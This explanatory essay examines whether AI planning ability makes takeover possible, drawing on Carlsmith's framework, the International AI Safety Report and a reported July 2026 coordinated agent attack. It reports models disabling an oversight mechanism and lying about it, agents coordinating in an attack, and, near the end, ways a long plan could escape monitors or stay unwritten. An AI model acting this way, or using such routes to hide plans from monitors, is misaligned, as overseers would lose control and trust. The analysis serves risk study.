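Putting a limit on table space would help to show how Gemini plans, but most arguments about takeover don't depend on the method. They concern systems that carry out plans in the real world, however those systems arrive at them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out one of the most detailed of these arguments and names three properties of the systems it concerns:

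- *Agentic planning*: the system makes plans and carries them out to achieve objectives, guided by a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: that model is accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.
- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

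A strategically aware system could predict the results of resisting a shutdown about as accurately as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans.

Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner if people can predict its behaviour by assuming it picks actions for their expected results, whatever algorithm it uses. The chess program AlphaZero meets this standard, but a thermostat doesn't. The system doesn't have to represent its goal explicitly, plan all the time or have long-term goals. Carlsmith was partly responding to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition of an optimizer requires internal search. Under Carlsmith's looser standard, it hardly matters whether the Sokoban agent's competing routes count as a search.

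The definition is stricter about what a system does with a plan. A model might continue the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" with a very good plan, but this counts as agentic planning only if the model chose its words to promote an objective of its own. A high score on competition problems therefore isn't enough to show that a model is an agentic planner.

### A plan that has to survive opposition

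In classical planning, a solution is a fixed list of actions. People who noticed a takeover would try to stop it, so the plan would have to cope with their responses:

- *Without opposition*: there is a list a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that reaches the goal.
- *With opposition*: there is an action a₁ such that, for every response r₁, there is an action a₂ such that, for every response r₂, and so on until the goal.

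With three possible responses at each of five points, a complete plan has to cover 3⁵, or 243, sequences. Human strategists don't write all of these out, and an AI system wouldn't have to either. But it would need to predict the likely responses and have a fallback when it was wrong. It would probably also have to keep the same goal for weeks or months, coordinate many copies of itself, and hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it.

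There is some evidence on each of these demands, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews much of it. In one laboratory test, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. In another case, a game-playing AI told another player that it had been silent because it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

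The best evidence on coordination comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated for several days and delegated work to each other, and about 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

| Demand | Closest evidence | Does the evidence meet it? |
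|---|---|---|
| Keep a goal for weeks or months | Software tasks that take people up to 27 hours; simulated businesses | Partly: the software tasks give frequent feedback, and some business agents broke down |
| Predict how people will respond | Lies to a single player or evaluator | Barely |
| Have fallback options | Agents that revise their plans after each step | Partly: nobody was trying to make them fail |
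| Coordinate copies | The July 2026 attack | Yes, for several days |
| Conceal the plan | False statements in laboratory tests; models that recognise when they are being tested | Partly: the models usually fail in basic ways or get caught |

There is least evidence that models can plan around other people's reactions. Predicting how a government, a company and the public will react is much harder than inventing an excuse for one player. Even in chess, where a network faces a single opponent, researchers found only incomplete evidence that the network considers the opponent's replies.

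### The argument that models cannot plan, so they cannot take over

Kambhampati's joke about stopping a rogue GPT-4 with a simple planning problem compresses an argument that some people make seriously:

1. A takeover requires long-range planning.
2. Language models cannot plan.
3. Therefore, current language models pose no risk of takeover.

Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath and Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt came close to this position in August 2024. They had studied whether language models gain unexpected abilities as they grow, and found no sign of complex reasoning. According to IFLScience's *AI models like ChatGPT do not pose an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi described a fear that larger models "might acquire hazardous abilities including reasoning and planning" and said the study showed it was not valid. The University of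 Bath's announcement, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*, called the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" but accepted that people could misuse them.

Other well-known sceptics accept only part of the argument. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that language models "can't plan anything other than things they've been trained on". He also called an existential threat "preposterous", but his main reason was that intelligent systems needn't want to dominate anyone. In a 2025 talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he still listed planning among the abilities AI research needed to develop.

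The second premise was reasonable when people had only GPT-4's results to go on, but it is now false for classical planning. The Bath announcement predicted that larger models were very unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, and OpenAI released o1-preview a month later. The prediction was about model size, though, and o1's improvement came largely from a different kind of training. LeCun's version is harder to refute, because outsiders don't know what the strongest models trained on. Gemini's success on disguised domains that it didn't recognise counts against his view, but Gemini could still have used a general routine.

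Defenders of the argument can narrow the premise and say that language models cannot plan for months against people who resist them. This may well be true today, but block puzzles were never good evidence for it, since a skilled general or politician might also do badly at the disguised versions. The argument seemed strong partly because "planning" meant strategy in the first premise and puzzle-solving in the second. The narrower version also supports only a temporary conclusion, because agents can complete increasingly long tasks.

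### Catastrophe without one long plan

Carlsmith supports the first premise by arguing that a system that doesn't seek power has only the power people have given it and won't resist correction. Such a system can still do a lot of harm, but it is harder to see why people would fail to contain the damage.

One way around this is for a person to supply the strategy. In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), the blogger Noah Smith argued that chatbots couldn't end humanity because they only talked, and only when asked. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (February 2026), he wrote that this had overlooked how much a model could do by writing and running code. His greatest fear is now a terrorist who uses AI to create and release deadly viruses. The AI would need great technical skill but no long-term goal of its own. This would be a catastrophe but not an AI takeover,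 so it refutes the broader claim that AI that can't plan is safe, without refuting the first premise.

People could also give up control gradually, without any AI planning to take power. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine oversight, but even then the planner doesn't have to be a single program. Carlsmith allows an agentic planner to consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans by itself.

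An agent might also get a long way by overcoming one obstacle at a time, as agents do on day-long software tasks. But this is riskier against people, because a failed step can alert them. Suppose each step carries a 2% chance that someone notices and shuts the agent down. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

After a failed step, the agent has lost its access, so it can't fix the step and continue as it could in software work. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 94%. But the attempts would hardly be independent if people improved their defences after the first one failed. Short plans are therefore enough for a takeover only if people are slow to notice or respond, or if the agents become so capable that the response no longer matters.

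### From rhymes and puzzles to strategy

Planned rhymes and solved puzzles can also lead people to expect too much of models. Claude chose "rabbit" before writing its line, and that choice shaped the words leading up to it, but the goal lasted for only one line and nobody tried to stop Claude from reaching it. The competition plans are hundreds of steps long, but the PDDL description gives the model every relevant fact and every possible action. In a real conflict, much of the work is finding out what the facts and possible actions are.

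An excellent planner can also lack strategic awareness entirely. AlphaGo plans moves in the board game Go better than any person, but its model of the world covers only the board. However good it became at Go, it couldn't plan to avoid being switched off, because its model doesn't include the computer it runs on or the people using it.

Language models learn a great deal about people and institutions from text, but there is much less evidence that they use this knowledge in long plans of their own. Carlsmith made the same point about GPT-3 in 2021, arguing that even if such a model understood power well, it would count as strategically aware only if it used that understanding to make plans.

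### The Safety Report's assessment and the months since

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. They judged that current systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible.

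They also separated three conditions for loss of control. The systems must have the necessary capabilities, they must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. For example, a model with access to cloud computing would have much more opportunity to try to copy itself than a customer service chatbot. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some consider loss of control implausible, and others think it could lead to human extinction.

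The judgment about long tasks quickly became outdated. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take people about half an hour. By November, METR's time horizons for the best public models had passed a day and were doubling about twice as fast as before. The two figures use different standards of reliability, but that can't explain the whole gap. The July attack also showed that agents could work together for days on real computer systems.

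Autonomous work over several days is now feasible in at least some software settings. Bengio and colleagues' conclusion may still hold for work over weeks or months. They also expected loss of control to require many abilities used together over a long period in the real world. The July attack combined several of these abilities, but it didn't test whether the agents could keep operating despite a determined effort to remove them.

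### Christiano's warning and the case for less worry

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. In the version he published with Wiblin, a takeover means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" as humans do now, and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance at about 50% if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and hopes it is much lower with precautions. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at over 10%. Both stress that such numbers are subjective.

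Christiano treats the July attack as an early warning. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano was more measured in BetaKit's October article *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, where he said that the harms so far were "very small-scale", but that similar behaviour in very powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks might cause irreversible harm.

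The comparison is more useful for judging the agents' coordination and persistence than their strategy, because the missing steps would have required them to anticipate human resistance and plan to defeat it.

But Christiano's forecast depends mostly on how fast agents improve, not on whether today's agents can do this. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development, mainly because AI is starting to automate AI research. Christiano also said in the interview that a similar incident with a much stronger model, such as a future GPT-10, could be hard for humanity to recover from.

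Zvi largely shares Christiano's concern but suspects many people would reject this last claim. He also lists several ways such an incident could end better. The system might reach its target score and stop seeking more control. It might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice in time.

*These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control*, an online essay from before the July attack, makes a broader case for calm about agents built on language models. It gives five reasons:

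- Such agents seem to reach a ceiling at roughly the level of a smart human, so they won't invent technology that gives them a decisive advantage.
- They can't easily improve themselves, because a better model needs a new training run that takes weeks or months and a lot of computing power.
- Progress will therefore be gradual.
- AI companies now try to build models that don't take over, whereas some developers used to accept a takeover by a benevolent AI.
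- Few groups may be able to remove a model's safeguards so thoroughly that it tries to take over. The essay expresses the hope that this would require training a new model from scratch.

The first point looks weakest now, because BetaKit's October article describes a decade's worth of progress in mathematics in a single month, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling near human level. The second is stronger, since training runs still need enormous resources that people control. But that control offers less protection if AI systems do most of the research and people can't follow it, as Christiano expects. Companies' good intentions help only if their training methods work.

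### Ability and motive

A system that could plan a takeover might never try to. LeCun's main argument, as he told TIME, is that people want to dominate because they evolved in social groups with hierarchies, and that developers have no reason to build that drive into AI.

Carlsmith argues that a strategically aware planner may seek power even if it doesn't value power for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any objective. For example, a system whose only goal is to finish a task has some reason to prevent people from switching it off before it finishes. If this is right, ability and motive aren't fully independent, because a better planner will more often find that power would help.

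Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes this step, arguing that a system can push towards a goal in many situations without taking every opportunity to advance it. Grace imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable. They make strategic plans and forecast the market, but they don't try to control everyone's brains, because they learned to behave like someone running a business. Companies might also prefer such systems, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unexpected ways.

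In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin doubts that current models have the kind of goal-seeking they would need to protect themselves or gather resources robustly, and thinks such goal-seeking may require some awareness of their own existence. Lacking this goal-seeking would limit the models' capabilities as well as their goals.

Experiments on planning can't settle these disagreements, because researchers supply the goal, such as stacking blocks or repairing a program. Evidence about motive has to come from cases where a system pursues something other than the goal it was given. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment much like Hubinger and colleagues' example of the red doors. An agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. Christiano has a similar worry that training makes language models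 seek high scores instead of doing what people intended. Grace's Walmart manager and a power-seeking planner of the kind Carlsmith describes could plan equally well, and only their behaviour when power became available would distinguish them.

### Where a long plan would have to be kept

GPT-5.4 could follow a path for only about seven steps in one forward pass, so a model is very unlikely to be able to work out weeks of strategy in a single pass. A model's internal activity also doesn't normally carry over to a new session. With the usual designs, a long plan would therefore probably have to be written down in the model's reasoning, notes, messages to other copies or the files an agent is working on, where people would have a chance to find it.

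There are at least two exceptions. Networks that feed their internal activity back into themselves could do much more of the planning out of sight. A system also wouldn't need a written plan if training had given it a simple rule, such as accepting more access whenever someone offers it, which would be a form of amortized planning. Following that rule could bring the system a lot of power over several months, with no plan recorded anywhere.

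Even when a plan is written down, someone has to read it. To investigate the July attack, Wijk and colleagues obtained more than a thousand extremely long transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also did this work weeks after the attack, but to stop a takeover, someone would have to understand the text while the plan was under way.

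The text also has to reflect the real reasoning. The maze experiments showed that a network can benefit from written steps that make no sense for the problem it is solving. Notes and messages may reveal more than private reasoning does. A note that an agent relies on the next day has to contain the information it needs, and a message to another copy has to make sense to that copy, though neither has to be clear to a human reader.

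Every message that helps the copies work together could therefore also expose them. Training can weaken this protection. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising a model for evading oversight sometimes produces outputs that evade the monitors. Punishing a model whenever it writes down a harmful plan may teach it to write the plan less openly.
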